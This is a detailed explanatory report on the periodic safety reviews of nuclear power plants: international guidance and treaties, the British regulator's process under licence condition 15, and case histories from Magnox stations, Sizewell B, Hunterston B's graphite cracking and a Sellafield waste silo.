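In 2013 the IAEA listed eight kinds of change that are likely within a decade. Some concern the plant, such as ageing, accumulated modifications and new ways of operating it. Others concern the staff, management or neighbourhood. The rest are new standards and science, and the experience operators gain. The draft adds two more: lessons from major events at other sites, and new information about hazards. Saudi Arabia proposed an eleventh, because reactors that vary their output to balance wind and solar power go through more cycles of heat and pressure. The IAEA replied that the review of plant design already covers this.

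These are good reasons to review a plant regularly, but they would support an interval of eight or twelve years almost as well. The IAEA separately argues against waiting longer because important problems would stay hidden, and the people who carried out the last review would leave and take their knowledge with them. On a much shorter cycle, such as five years, an operator would hardly finish one review before starting the next if the review takes up to three years and the improvements take several more.

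Ten years is therefore a sensible convention, not the result of a calculation. In SSG-25, published in 2013, the IAEA called the interval "reasonable" and justified it by "international experience", which largely meant what regulators were already doing. The draft is firmer and says operators "should" follow it.

A fixed interval can also delay the use of new standards. If a standard appears just after the cut-off date, nearly ten years may pass before anyone systematically compares the plant with it, so routine checks and special reviews have to cover the gap. After Fukushima, European governments ordered immediate "stress tests" of how plants would withstand earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling, rather than waiting for the next periodic reviews. ENSREG (2012), the group of European nuclear regulators that oversaw the tests, published a recommendation that operators re-evaluate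 natural hazards "as often as appropriate but at least every 10 years". Under that recommendation, ten years is the maximum interval, and new evidence can justify an earlier review.

### Continuous review as an alternative

The IAEA accepts that a country may forgo periodic reviews and instead have its operators and regulator deal with each problem, event and new standard as it arises. It considers that this approach can achieve the same results if it has enough "scope, frequency, depth and rigour" and meets the objectives of a periodic review. The approach also spreads improvements over time, so the operator does not face a large batch at once.

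The global assessment is the difficult part. Someone reviewing the three findings about the generator one at a time could have accepted each of them. A continuous system needs someone whose job is to consider such findings together, but the IAEA's guidance on alternatives does not explain how to arrange this.

The United States relies on continuous oversight rather than periodic reviews. An IAEA team of 20 experts suggested that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learn from other countries' periodic reviews. *Evaluation and Analysis of A Few International Periodic Safety Review Summary Reports* (Chopra, Diercks and colleagues, 2013), a study for the NRC, then examined 14 documents from nine countries, including one on Sizewell B. Many of the technical problems they described had also appeared at American plants, so continuous oversight seems able to find much of what periodic reviews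 find. But the documents also described some possible problems that American plants did not commonly report.

That second result is hard to interpret. The foreign plants may have had different problems. Chopra and colleagues also worked from regulators' assessments rather than the operators' own reviews, so they could not tell how each problem was first found.

In 1990 Canada had no periodic safety reviews because it renewed each plant's licence every two or three years. It has since moved to longer licences and adopted the reviews.

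### International obligations

SSG-25 is guidance and ranks below the IAEA's safety requirements, which oblige the operator to carry out systematic safety assessments throughout a plant's life, "at regular intervals and as frequently as necessary". The requirements set no interval in years and expressly allow alternative arrangements. They become legally binding on a country mainly when its government writes them into law or accepts the IAEA's help with a project. The IAEA is revising these requirements too. It can send experts to check a country's periodic reviews against IAEA standards.

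The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, is a binding treaty. Article 14 requires comprehensive and systematic safety assessments before a plant operates and throughout its life, and it too sets no fixed interval. In 2015 the members declared that assessments should take place "periodically and regularly", but the declaration created no legal duty.

The Convention has no court or fines. Members write reports on their own performance, normally every three years, and question each other about them. The United States takes part on the same terms as other members, and prepared a report, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), for the April 2026 meeting in Vienna. A country can therefore belong to the Convention without requiring IAEA-style periodic reviews.

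European rules are more specific. WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, publishes "reference levels" that its members have agreed to put into their national systems (WENRA, 2021). They require the operator to review each plant at least every ten years, cover all 14 factors and make every reasonably practicable improvement "in a timely manner". The reference levels are a commitment between regulators, so a member of the public could not enforce them in court.

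The European Union went further after Fukushima. The nuclear safety directive of Euratom, the European community for nuclear energy, was amended in 2014 and requires licence holders to reassess their installations at least every ten years under the regulator's control. They must check that the plant still complies with its design basis and look for improvements in light of ageing, operating experience, research and international standards. Each member state must achieve what the directive requires through national law, and the European Commission can take a state to court if it fails to do so.

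### What happens if the review is late

National law determines what the review means for a particular plant. In France, operating licences have no end date, but the operator, EDF, has to show every ten years that its reactors will meet the safety requirements for the next ten. EDF must compare the reactors with current standards and the state of the art, according to the Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency.

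The fourth French review matters most, because EDF's reactors had a design life of 40 years. It is wider in scope than the others, and a reactor can run from 40 to 50 years only on the basis of this review. Umweltbundesamt's *LTE French 1300 MWe reactor fleet* (2025) counts 20 reactors of the 1,300-megawatt type that are at or near 40 years old. EDF built its reactors in large series, so it can study a shared design once and then examine each reactor's own condition. Among the documents Chopra and colleagues examined, just three covered 34 similar French reactors.

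Finland had a stricter arrangement at the time of the 1990 survey. Its operating licences lasted only ten years, so an operator that failed to satisfy the regulator would lose its permission to run. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the licence continued but required the operator to carry out the review every ten years.

If an operator is late with its review, a plant with a fixed-term licence has to stop when the licence expires unless the regulator acts, but a plant whose licence has no end date keeps running unless the regulator is willing to order a shutdown. An expiry date therefore gives the regulator more leverage, though it can also put pressure on the regulator to approve a weak review when the country needs the electricity.

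Britain's arrangement resembles the Belgian and Dutch one because the duty to review is in licence condition 15. The condition sets no interval. The Euratom directive did, but it stopped applying to Britain at the end of 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. Britain is still a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has no fixed interval, and ONR is still a member of WENRA, whose ten-year limit is not law. In practice, Britain's ten-year cycle now depends on ONR's guidance and each licensee's own written arrangements.

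## How a British periodic safety review runs

Licence condition 15 (LC15) has four paragraphs, which ONR reproduces in its handbook. The first requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for reviewing its safety cases periodically and systematically, and to follow them. The next two are the usual provisions that let ONR approve parts of the arrangements, which the licensee then can't change without ONR's approval. The fourth, LC15(4), lets ONR direct the licensee to carry out a review and report on it. ONR chooses the subject, the deadline and how often the licensee must repeat the review. It could order a review of a single matter, such as a site's flood defences.

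In practice, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rarely uses these formal powers. *LC 15*, its guide for inspectors (current version December 2025), explains that ONR regulates most reviews through derived powers, which come from the licensee's own procedures. For example, a procedure might require the licensee to send ONR each review by a certain date, and ONR can consider enforcement if the review is late.

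### Setting the date

LC15 does not set an interval between reviews, so the licensee chooses one and has to justify it. In TAG-001, its June 2026 guide to safety cases and their review, ONR tells inspectors to expect no more than ten years between reviews unless the licensee has a robust justification for waiting longer. For a power reactor, the first review normally takes place within ten years of when fuel is first loaded. For other plants, the ten years start when staff begin commissioning the plant with radioactive material.

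A licensee may ask to change the date of its review. It might bring the review forward because a component is ageing quickly or an accident abroad has changed what engineers know about a hazard. It might seek a delay so that the review coincides with a major inspection or the end of power generation, but it has to make its case in good time.

A new safety case can also replace a periodic review. For instance, a station that has just removed all its fuel may write a new case because its hazards have changed. If the work behind that case covers everything a periodic review would, ONR may accept it instead, and the next review is due ten years after the licensee adopts the new case.

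On a site with many plants, the licensee may review them in rotation as long as it reaches each one within ten years. A company with several sites can examine its central policies and standards once, in a "corporate" review, and then have each site check how well it applies them.

### Reviews between the ten-yearly ones

ONR's LC15 guide suggests that a licensee's arrangements should include short-term reviews, a full review about every ten years, and exceptional reviews after events such as incidents. Short-term reviews may be annual or coincide with the planned shutdowns that LC30 requires.

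Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, shuts down every 18 months to refuel, and since 1996 its operator has needed consent to start it up again. *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the shutdown that began on 22 May 2026. The operator, EDF, had to show that competent people had done the scheduled inspections and maintenance, and to justify anything it postponed. ONR assigned specialists from six fields to check samples of the work.

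During that shutdown, a monitoring system had indicated a loose part in one of the steam generators, which transfer heat from the reactor's water to the turbine circuit. EDF searched but found no loose part or damage, and could not explain the alarm. It argued that restarting would still be within its existing safety case, and gave the operators extra guidance for the start-up. ONR's inspectors accepted this and recommended consent.

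A shutdown review of this kind tests the plant against the safety case, whereas the ten-yearly review also tests the safety case against current standards. The ten-yearly review looks at least ten years ahead and considers the rest of the plant's life, including its clean-out and dismantling. Looking far ahead matters most for a radioactive waste store, because switching it off would not remove the hazard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's earlier guide, *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (TAG-050, 2022), suggested looking about 50 years ahead if a site has no practical alternative to such a store.

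Under TAG-050, ONR also expected an interim review every one to three years, depending on the plant. At a minimum, the licensee had to consider the combined effect of modifications, incidents and changes to its organisation since the last review. TAG-001 gives no such interval. Inspectors can still point to the annual reviews mentioned in the LC15 guide, but a licensee that wants to do less between full reviews can now argue for it more easily. The written interval was useful because small modifications are easy to lose track of over ten years.

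### Credit for continuous review

A licensee may spread the work over the ten years by reviewing different subjects at different intervals in a continuous programme. It might examine fire protection every three years and the strength of its buildings every eight. EDF does something similar at its advanced gas-cooled reactors, where interim "safety case health reviews" supply evidence for the ten-yearly review. At Sizewell B, EDF has instead examined the safety case in depth once a decade.

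ONR gives credit for a continuous review programme but still expects a full review every ten years. The licensee can summarise the programme's findings and the improvements made, without repeating the work. It must also fill any gaps and describe the safety of the whole plant for the coming period. In ONR's view, separate reviews are unlikely to show by themselves that a plant will be safe for another ten years. The licensee must not delay improvements until the ten-yearly report.

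### The timetable

The table shows ONR's example programme for a high-hazard plant, taken from TAG-001. The licensee and ONR agree on the actual dates, and ONR expects both to keep to them.

| When | What the licensee does | What ONR does |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 years before submission | Completes its plan and gives ONR a timetable | May discuss the scope and its expectations |
| About 1 year before | Has identified any major improvements or analysis needed, and has started work | Warns of problems it foresees |
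| Submission | Submits the review and a progress report on improvements | Begins its own assessment, if it is making one |
| About 9 months after | Considers ONR's findings | Provides its findings, if it has assessed the review |
| About 1 year after (the "decision date") | Aims to have finished the necessary improvements, and confirms how it will deal with ONR's findings | Confirms its view of the review and what it intends to do next |
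| About 15 to 18 months after | Continues any remaining work | May publish its assessment |
| About 3 years after | Confirms that it has finished all outstanding work, except where ONR has agreed otherwise | May publish a closing report |

The early discussions cover the review's scope and the modern standards the licensee will use for comparison. They do not commit ONR to accepting the result. TAG-050 warned inspectors not to steer the licensee towards a structure that would make their own work easier, because the review is meant to be useful mainly to the company that runs the plant.

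The licensee then has to bring together engineers, safety case specialists and people who operate and maintain the plant. They walk round the plant to check that it matches the documents, and they compare the safety case with current standards, roughly following the IAEA's 14 safety factors. They also review the company's management. Under TAG-050, ONR wanted them to look for weaknesses in this part instead of defending the status quo, for example by asking whether senior managers watch the right indicators and whether staff feel able to challenge decisions. People independent of the work assess its scope and results, which the nuclear safety committee also considers if the licensee's arrangements require it.

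If the review shows that the plant needs a modification, the licensee justifies it under LC22 like any other modification. The licensee should not wait for ONR's view of the whole review before starting. Meanwhile, ONR's inspectors raise questions and try to settle most of them as they go. They reserve formal "findings" for matters that need more work from the licensee, and ONR tracks each finding until the licensee has dealt with it.

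The programme takes about five years from the plan to the last improvement, and the licensee then has roughly another five before the next plan is due. Because the process is so long, the information can be old by the time the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides. According to ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025), EDF began its third review of Sizewell B in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. The review's cut-off date was 1 April 2021, almost four years before ONR decided in January 2025.

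### What happens to a shortfall

Suppose a review finds a shortfall: the supports of an emergency water tank could fail in an earthquake that current standards require a plant to withstand.

Under the LC15 guide, the licensee should rank the shortfall by its importance to nuclear safety and estimate the risk it creates, so that it can deal with the largest risks first. Engineers can estimate how strong an earthquake the tank would survive, but they would find it much harder to quantify the risk from some other shortfalls, such as a lack of experienced maintenance staff.

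Each licensee designs its own ranking scheme. At Sizewell B, EDF used Category A for significant issues that it had to resolve by the decision date, and Category B for those with later deadlines. Less important issues joined the station's ordinary workload. EDF put no issues in Category A, 42 in Category B and 295 in the lowest group. A company has an incentive to rank its own problems low, since it would have to fix a Category A item within about a year of submission. ONR's specialists therefore check the ranking as well as the engineering. For instance, the inspector who assessed the probabilistic safety analysis accepted most, but not all, of EDF's categories in that field.

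The licensee may need a temporary measure until it can fix the fault. For the water tank, it might keep a mobile pump and hoses on the site, then strengthen the tank's supports during the next long shutdown. The temporary measure has to be good enough to justify running the plant in the meantime.

Like the IAEA, ONR expects the licensee to consider its shortfalls together. But the licensee should not delay an obviously worthwhile improvement while it works out the perfect programme.

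If the licensee decides not to fix a shortfall, it has to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). TAG-050 gave three arguments that it might use:

- The improvement would help only during normal operation, and the plant would close before the work was finished. The licensee had to guarantee the closing date, for example in a letter to ONR. Otherwise it had to assume at least ten more years of operation.
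- Modifying the plant to meet modern standards was physically impossible or impracticable.
- The cost, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

TAG-001 omits the list but still relies on ONR's general guidance on ALARP, so a licensee can presumably use the same arguments. The second argument might apply to the water tank if the concrete underneath could not take stronger bolts, but the licensee might still be able to reduce the load on the supports by keeping less water in the tank.

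### Serious defects, and plants that cannot justify ten more years

If the review reveals a major shortfall that compromises the plant's safety, the licensee has to act immediately, even if the review is unfinished. To comply with LC23, the licensee may have to stop the affected operation until it has made an improvement or found a sound justification for continuing. An inspector who learns of such a shortfall should also act without waiting for the licensee's report.

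In other cases, the plant is safe today but the licensee cannot show that it will stay safe until the next review. ONR noted in TAG-050 that this can happen when a plant becomes older than any other of its kind, so that nobody has direct experience of how its materials will behave. The licensee might, for example, have good evidence to support four more years of operation but not ten.

ONR does not automatically require the plant to close at once. The licensee needs an adequate safety case for the present and a strategy for managing safety up to the date when the plant has to shut down. Under TAG-001, the strategy should include:

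- a demonstration that continued operation is appropriate and the risk is ALARP, after considering engineering improvements, better procedures and restrictions on how the plant runs
- clear arrangements for a safe and timely shutdown, and for any hazards that remain afterwards
- a robust process for managing uncertainty in the meantime
- any research needed to support the rest of the strategy.

This approach is reasonable if the evidence for the shorter period is strong, because the uncertainty is about later years. But the licensee may treat the closing date as provisional and ask for another short extension each time that date approaches. ONR's best protection against this is that the licensee would need new evidence for each extension, because the old safety case would no longer cover the plant.

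### How closely ONR looks

ONR does not assess every review in detail. The options in TAG-050 ranged from no assessment to detailed work by specialists. In between, a team could make a brief inspection, or the project inspector could form a view from what ONR already knew about the plant. The choice depended on the size of the hazard and how much the plant had changed since its last review. TAG-001 says only that ONR may assess the submission "if appropriate".

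For Sizewell B, ONR carried out 15 assessments, on subjects from chemistry to leadership. A small laboratory that has hardly changed in ten years might receive none. In that case, perhaps nobody outside the company, apart from the independent members of its safety committee, will read the review critically. ONR can defend this because its inspectors visit the site between reviews and because the legal duty belongs to the licensee. However, under TAG-050, ONR was to decide the level of assessment at the start of the process, before it could know whether the review would be any good.

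When ONR assesses a review, it judges how well the licensee has carried it out and whether it supports continued operation for the next period. ONR's decision neither renews nor ends the licence, which has no expiry date. In January 2025 ONR found parts of the Sizewell B review inadequate and said it could not yet judge whether the station was suitable to run until 2035. The station kept running, because neither EDF nor ONR's inspectors had found an immediate safety problem.

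### When the review is inadequate

If a review falls short, inspectors use ONR's Enforcement Management Model to choose a response. TAG-050 listed three powers ONR might use: directing the licensee under LC15(4) to carry out a further review, ordering it under LC31 to stop operating, or serving an improvement notice requiring specific work. TAG-001 refers more generally to "a variety of regulatory powers", but all three remain available because they come from the licence and statute.

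ONR usually has milder options. Its decision letter to EDF on the Sizewell B review was also an enforcement letter, and ONR required the company to resubmit the inadequate parts. ONR kept the decision date for the next review at January 2035. If the ten-year period had restarted when EDF resubmitted its work, the company would have gained time by doing a poor review.

A licensee that openly reports its own shortfalls, along with short-term and long-term remedies, can generally expect ONR not to use its formal powers. This incentive is sensible because ONR reads only a sample of the evidence and depends on the licensee to disclose the rest. Inspectors should still consider formal action if the shortfall is significant or the licensee's response is inadequate.

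### What changed in June 2026

TAG-050 covered periodic reviews in 37 pages, while TAG-001 covers both periodic reviews and safety cases in 44 pages. TAG-001 keeps the basic review programme, including the expectation of a review every ten years and a decision date one year after submission.

TAG-001 leaves out some of the detail in TAG-050 that gave inspectors a firm position in an argument. Under TAG-050, the licensee was to finish all its improvements by the decision date unless ONR had agreed otherwise. If that was not reasonably practicable, it had two more years, and it needed a strong case to take longer. Under TAG-001, the licensee "should usually aim" to finish by the decision date. TAG-001 keeps the three-year point in its example timetable but drops the instruction to make a strong case for going beyond it. It also omits TAG-050's annexes on leadership, radiation protection and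 plants that are being dismantled.

These cuts help a licensee with a simple plant and a good record, because it can now design a shorter review without explaining why it has departed from a long list of expectations. They make an inspector's job harder when a licensee is slow or evasive, because more depends on the inspector's judgement of what is timely or proportionate. The change is also incomplete, because ONR's LC15 inspection guide, last revised six months before TAG-001 appeared, still refers inspectors to TAG-050 for what a review should contain.

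## What periodic reviews have found and changed at British sites

British inspectors were asking for reviews of old reactors before licence condition 15 (LC15) existed. The country's first nuclear power stations had *Magnox* reactors, named after the magnesium alloy that encased their uranium fuel. The 26 reactors, at 11 stations, started up between 1956 and 1971. Their owners had based the investment on a working life of 20 to 25 years. In the late 1970s, the owners asked to run the reactors for longer. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would agree only if each station had a *long-term safety review*.

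### Twelve weaknesses in the Magnox stations

Each owner had to confirm that its station was safe, look for anything that might limit the station's life, and compare the station with modern standards. Inspectors assessing the first two reviews, of Berkeley and Bradwell, identified 12 safety issues that probably applied to most of the other stations. In 1988 the owners agreed to give these issues priority at all stations, without waiting for each station's own review.

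Several of the issues concerned a lack of backup. The inspectors wanted each reactor to have a way of shutting down that did not depend on its control rods, and a second means of supplying water to the boilers after a shutdown. They also asked the owners to consider an emergency centre where staff could monitor the reactor if an accident made the control room unusable. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs* (2000) cites a 1994 estimate that this programme had cost the owners about £100 million. That is roughly £5 million for each of the 20 reactors that kept running. A routine inspection could easily miss such gaps, because a station with only one shutdown system might be working exactly as designed.

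The standard licence conditions, including LC15, date from 1990, and periodic reviews followed the long-term reviews. After each review, the inspectors listed the further work they required.

| Station | Long-term review: year and requirements | Periodic review: year and requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Bradwell | 1987: 17 | 1992: 48 |
| Calder Hall and Chapelcross | 1990: 19 | 1996: 35 |
| Hinkley Point A | 1991: 49 | 1995: 20 |
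| Dungeness A | 1994: 43 | 1996: 21 |
| Sizewell A | 1995: 45 | 1996: 30 |
| Oldbury | 1995: 32 | 1998: 19 |
| Wylfa | 1995: 30 | Not due until 2004 |

These counts are a poor guide to how safe each station was. Of Bradwell's 48 requirements, 21 were minor and nine were important enough that the owner had to meet them before restarting the reactors. Most of the later reviews also came soon after the first round, when the owners had only just compared the plant with modern standards, so these reviews led to fewer modifications and more analysis.

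The owner of Sizewell A shut both reactors between December 1995 and August 1996 for inspections connected with the periodic review, and engineers found defective welds in three of the boiler shells on Reactor 2. Inspectors required the owner to repair the welds to modern standards and test the metal around them before restarting that reactor, and they gave permission in March 1999. Every other Magnox reactor that went through a periodic review in the 1990s could keep operating while its owner did the follow-up work.

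The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate reported that this work had taken longer than expected at every station. Urgent operational work came first, some of the analysis proved harder than anyone had thought, and both the owners and the Inspectorate were short of specialists. Earthquake protection took longest. It was one of the 12 issues that the owners agreed to tackle in 1988, but methods of analysis then improved and engineers had to reassess the stations. At Wylfa, they expected to be strengthening equipment until 2003.

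### Did the reviews close any stations?

Three Magnox stations closed before their owners had completed the work that inspectors required after long-term reviews. At Berkeley, the inspectors wanted a satisfactory programme of modifications and difficult inspections by March 1989, and the owner closed the station on the last day of that month. Hunterston A could not run beyond March 1990 unless its owner resolved all the key requirements. In March 1989, the owner announced that it would close the station by the 1990 deadline. Both owners gave economic reasons.

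Neutrons gradually make steel brittle, and the reactor vessels at Trawsfynydd had received more than twice the neutron dose of any other steel Magnox vessel. The reactors shut in February 1991 while the owner tried to produce a better safety case for the vessels. The owner gave up in July 1993 because maintaining adequate safety margins would have cost too much.

In its 2000 report, the Inspectorate first says that the owners closed these stations because they could not justify continued operation, but later stresses economics. The two explanations are compatible. The inspectors did not order the closures, but the reviews showed each owner what it would have to spend to keep an old station running, and the owners decided it was not worth the money.

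Hinkley Point A shows that passing a periodic review does not rule out later safety problems. In 1991 the inspectors cleared its reactor vessels only until the end of that year because they had doubts about the weld metal. The owner supplied more evidence, and the station passed its periodic review in April 1995. In December 1999, less than five years later, new uncertainties about the vessels' materials undermined the safety case, and both reactors had to stay shut. The owner submitted a revised case, but the inspectors wanted more assurance, and in May 2000 the owner closed the station for business reasons.

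### Sizewell B's third review

In January 2015 ONR accepted the second periodic review of Sizewell B and announced that EDF had shown the station could run safely until 2025 (ONR, 2015). It said the review would not be complete until EDF had delivered an agreed programme of work, and that ONR would monitor progress. When ONR assessed the third review ten years later, EDF had still not finished some of that work.

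The third review covered the station's management, its staffing and all the plant that matters to nuclear safety, except a used-fuel store that is due its own review by 2027. EDF left out decommissioning because it hopes to run the station until at least 2055, 20 years beyond the planned closing date. EDF's staff recorded 337 issues, most of low significance.

EDF's independent assessors examined the review, and its nuclear safety committee supported it in November 2023. After these internal checks, ONR's specialists carried out their 15 assessments and still judged the review inadequate in three of them: fault studies, internal hazards such as fires and burst pipes, and external hazards such as storms.

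On fault studies, EDF argued that the safety case written for the start of operation 30 years earlier was still essentially fit for purpose, and that previous reviews had compared it with the standards of their day. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the inspector found too little evidence that EDF had compared the safety case with today's standards. The inspector had assessed only the review, not the safety case itself, so this finding does not show that the plant was unsafe.

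The external hazards inspector found that EDF had not properly established how severe a flood or heatwave the station should be able to withstand. EDF had given only limited attention to climate change, although it wants the station to run for another 30 years. ONR told it to recalculate the hazards from the sea, heavy rain and high air temperatures, and to show that the station could cope with the new values.

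The internal hazards inspector was concerned about unfinished work from the second review. That review had given high priority to reducing the risk of flooding from the essential service water system, which supplies cooling water, and to the condition of the system's pipes in a tunnel. The usual two-year deadline for such improvements passed in January 2017. Eight years later, ONR was still asking for a credible plan. EDF accepted that its progress had been unsatisfactory but calculated that the remaining risk needed no immediate response.

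ONR made 16 formal findings. Five concerned probabilistic safety analysis, including its model of fires, which did not represent the plant well enough. Another required EDF to update the safety case for the casing of one reactor coolant pump, which had contained a repair since the start of its life and had low margins against fracture. The inspectors called EDF's review of its leadership and management open-minded and challenging, and its human factors review thorough.

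ONR concluded from the shortfalls that EDF's arrangements under LC15 were themselves inadequate. EDF agreed to revise its reports on hazards and on fault analysis, and ONR expected the fault analysis revision to be a large job. ONR also planned to inspect, by January 2028, how quickly EDF was dealing with its shortfalls. ONR has not announced that it accepts the revised reports, and its *EDF Energy* (2026), a report on the station for January to March 2026, does not mention them.

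During those three months, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rated every compliance inspection at Sizewell B Green, including one that covered the maintenance of ageing structures such as the sea defences. ONR reported that another inspector judged the sea defences structurally sound in the summer of 2026, before the reactor restarted. Neither result contradicts the periodic review. The inspectors were checking whether EDF had maintained its existing defences, while the reviewers had to ask whether those defences were high and strong enough for the floods now expected. A station can do well in maintenance inspections for years without anyone reassessing whether its defences are adequate.

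### The third reviews of the advanced gas-cooled reactors

EDF also carried out third reviews at its seven advanced gas-cooled reactor stations. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), which ONR wrote for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, dates them to 2016–2019. These reviews had the same overall structure as the one at Sizewell B.

ONR had already pointed out some of the shortfalls in the Sizewell B review when it assessed these earlier reviews, so EDF had several years to correct its method before submitting it. In 2025, EDF began to investigate why it had failed to learn from the earlier reviews. Using one method at all its stations can help a company spread good ideas quickly, but can also lead it to repeat the same omission at each station.

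Hunterston B, on the Ayrshire coast, had its third review in 2016. By then, engineers had found the first cracks in the graphite of both reactors. Less than two years later, one reactor had too many cracks to restart under its existing safety case.

### Graphite cracking at Hunterston B

Each reactor at Hunterston B had a core of about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, joined by keys that fitted into slots in their sides. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, and the bricks form the channels for the fuel and the control rods. Years of radiation make the bricks shrink and eventually crack, usually from the corner of a slot. Engineers had long expected cracking, and their main concern was that an earthquake might distort a badly cracked core enough to stop control rods from entering and shutting down the reactor.

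EDF found the first such crack in Reactor 4 in August 2014, in one of a few bricks known to shrink unusually fast. It found the first one in an ordinary fuel brick in October 2015, in Reactor 3. EDF then inspected the cores regularly during shutdowns and used a statistical model to estimate how many bricks had cracked in total.

In the safety case for Reactor 3, analysis showed that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and EDF set a lower operating allowance of 350 to leave a margin. Within the 350, no more than 180 bricks could have two cracks, and no more than 20 could have a single crack wider than 18 millimetres. In March 2018 an inspection showed that the reactor had exceeded 350. The model had underestimated the cracking because it did not account for an opening crack breaking the brick next to it. The reactor was still well below 700, but it stayed shut for more than two years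 while EDF prepared a new case.

Reactor 4 shut for inspection in October 2018, and its cracking was within the allowance. In August 2019 ONR let it restart for about four months (Dalton, 2019, *Hunterston Graphite Cracks / UK’s Regulator Says Reactor B-2 Can Restart*). Another inspection in early 2020 found the cracking in line with predictions, and EDF used the results to justify a further short run.

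On 27 August 2020, ONR agreed that Reactor 3 could operate for about six months. EDF had dropped the operating allowance. Instead, it made a pessimistic forecast of the cracking at the end of the six months and showed that the control rods would still enter a core with much more damage than forecast. It made a similar case for a last run of both reactors in April 2021.

| ONR's agreement | Reactor | Forecast of cracked bricks after six months | Number the safety case showed to be tolerable |
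|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 3 | 781 | 1,331 |
| April 2021 | 3 | 947 | 1,900 |
| April 2021 | 4 | 929 | 1,900 |

The tolerable number of cracked bricks had risen from 700 to 1,900 in about three years, and a sceptic could say that EDF raised the limit whenever the reactor approached it. EDF answered that its analysis had improved and that the total exaggerates the damage, because a brick with one narrow crack behaves almost like an intact one. Bricks with two or more cracks matter more. EDF forecast 49 of these in Reactor 3 by the end of the 2020 run, and had shown that the core could tolerate 300.

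The analysis also had errors whose correction weakened EDF's case. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) records that EDF's earlier model of the core had not properly captured how the building would rock in an earthquake. EDF also found that the keys at the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. Together, these findings meant that an earthquake might itself crack more bricks. When ONR's graphite specialist pressed EDF on this, EDF estimated that a once-in-10,000-years earthquake could add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks. That would bring the total to about 150, half of what the core could tolerate.

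ONR had other reasons for confidence. It made EDF update the forecast with the latest inspection results from Reactor 4, and independent advisers produced a similar forecast for ONR. It also agreed to only a few months of operation at a time, so the next inspection would reveal a mistake in the model before the cracking had gone much further. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) still made the restart depend on satisfactory results from inspections that spring. These precautions make the decisions defensible, even though the limit kept changing.

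EDF had already announced that it would start removing the fuel by 7 January 2022. Reactor 3 closed for good on 26 November 2021 and Reactor 4 on 7 January 2022. By April 2025 the station was free of fuel, and a new licensee, Nuclear Restoration Services, took over the site in April 2026.

The ten-yearly review played little part in finding or managing the cracks. Engineers found them through inspections during shutdowns, and the limit in the safety case kept Reactor 3 from restarting. ONR controlled each return to service through its power under LC22 to agree to changes in the safety case. A ten-year cycle would have been much too slow, because Reactor 3 went from its first crack in an ordinary brick to more than 350 cracked bricks in under two and a half years. The Magnox reviews had already led inspectors to conclude that some kinds of ageing, including that of graphite, need checking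 more often than every ten years.

### A silo that nobody can switch off

The Magnox Swarf Storage Silo at Sellafield holds scrap metal stripped from used Magnox fuel and stored under water. The metal corrodes and gives off hydrogen, which can explode, and the old building has been leaking radioactive water into the ground for several years. LC15 applies to the silo as it does to a reactor, but a reviewer who found the silo unfit for another ten years could not recommend closing it, because it stopped receiving waste long ago and the hazard is the waste already inside.

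A comparison with modern standards would produce a long list of shortfalls, many of which nobody could correct without first emptying the silo. A useful review would therefore focus on how fast Sellafield can remove the waste, whether the retrieval machines are reliable, and what can be done to contain the leak in the meantime. ONR could make the site more dangerous by halting retrievals over a minor shortfall.

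ONR's main tools here are the permissions it grants for retrieval work and the attention it gives the site. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the silo remained under significantly enhanced attention, along with another silo, an old storage pond and the facilities that hold plutonium. Sellafield made progress in removing waste from its ponds and silos during the year, but struggled to keep critical equipment working. ONR responded with what it called a flexible approach. That is reasonable when delay is a hazard, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish flexibility from tolerance of slow work, particularly without a firm date by which the silo must be empty.

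### How much difference have the reviews made?

The strongest evidence that periodic reviews add something to routine inspection is the physical changes made at the stations. Magnox stations gained a second way to shut down their reactors, and engineers at Sizewell A repaired defective boiler welds found during review inspections. A routine inspection might eventually have found those welds, but it is harder to see why the stations would have added backup shutdown systems without a comparison against modern standards.

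Other serious problems came to light outside the periodic reviews. In November 2023, four of the eight fans that circulate cooling gas through a reactor at Torness failed to run as intended after a planned shutdown. The other four cooled the reactor adequately. Torness had completed its third periodic review in 2019, but the more relevant failure was that staff had not promptly carried out the corrective actions from a similar event earlier in 2023. Eight years after Hartlepool's third review, ONR identified the need for improvement there through targeted work with the station. A review held every ten years is poorly suited to catching a backlog of repairs or a decline in management that develops over a few months.

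Slow follow-up also happens after other kinds of review. In 2023 a team of international experts visited Heysham 2, another of EDF's stations, to examine how it was run. The *OSART follow up mission report* found that 27 months later the station had resolved 32 per cent of the issues from that visit and was making satisfactory progress on another 63 per cent. But periodic reviews are particularly vulnerable to slow follow-up because the next fixed deadline may be a decade away. Bradwell's owner made the main improvements from its periodic review within two years, but at Sizewell B, EDF had not finished the work from one review when the next arrived.

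The full cost of a review is hard to establish. The £100 million for the Magnox programme covered only the 12 common issues, not the individual reviews or the inspectors' time. Lost electricity can cost as much as the engineering. Reactor 2 at Sizewell A could generate 210 megawatts, so its owner lost up to 4.7 million megawatt-hours while it was shut for 31 months, from August 1996 to March 1999. Part of that loss came from repairing defective welds, which the owner might have had to do anyway. At Sizewell B, EDF spent about three years preparing the latest review, and ONR spent another year assessing it. The rejected parts then needed more work.

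Nobody can weigh these costs against accidents prevented, because the number prevented is unknown. Every British station has to carry out reviews, so there are no similar stations without them to use as a comparison. Inspections, modifications and better training were also changing the stations, and some owners may have fixed problems early because they knew a review was coming.

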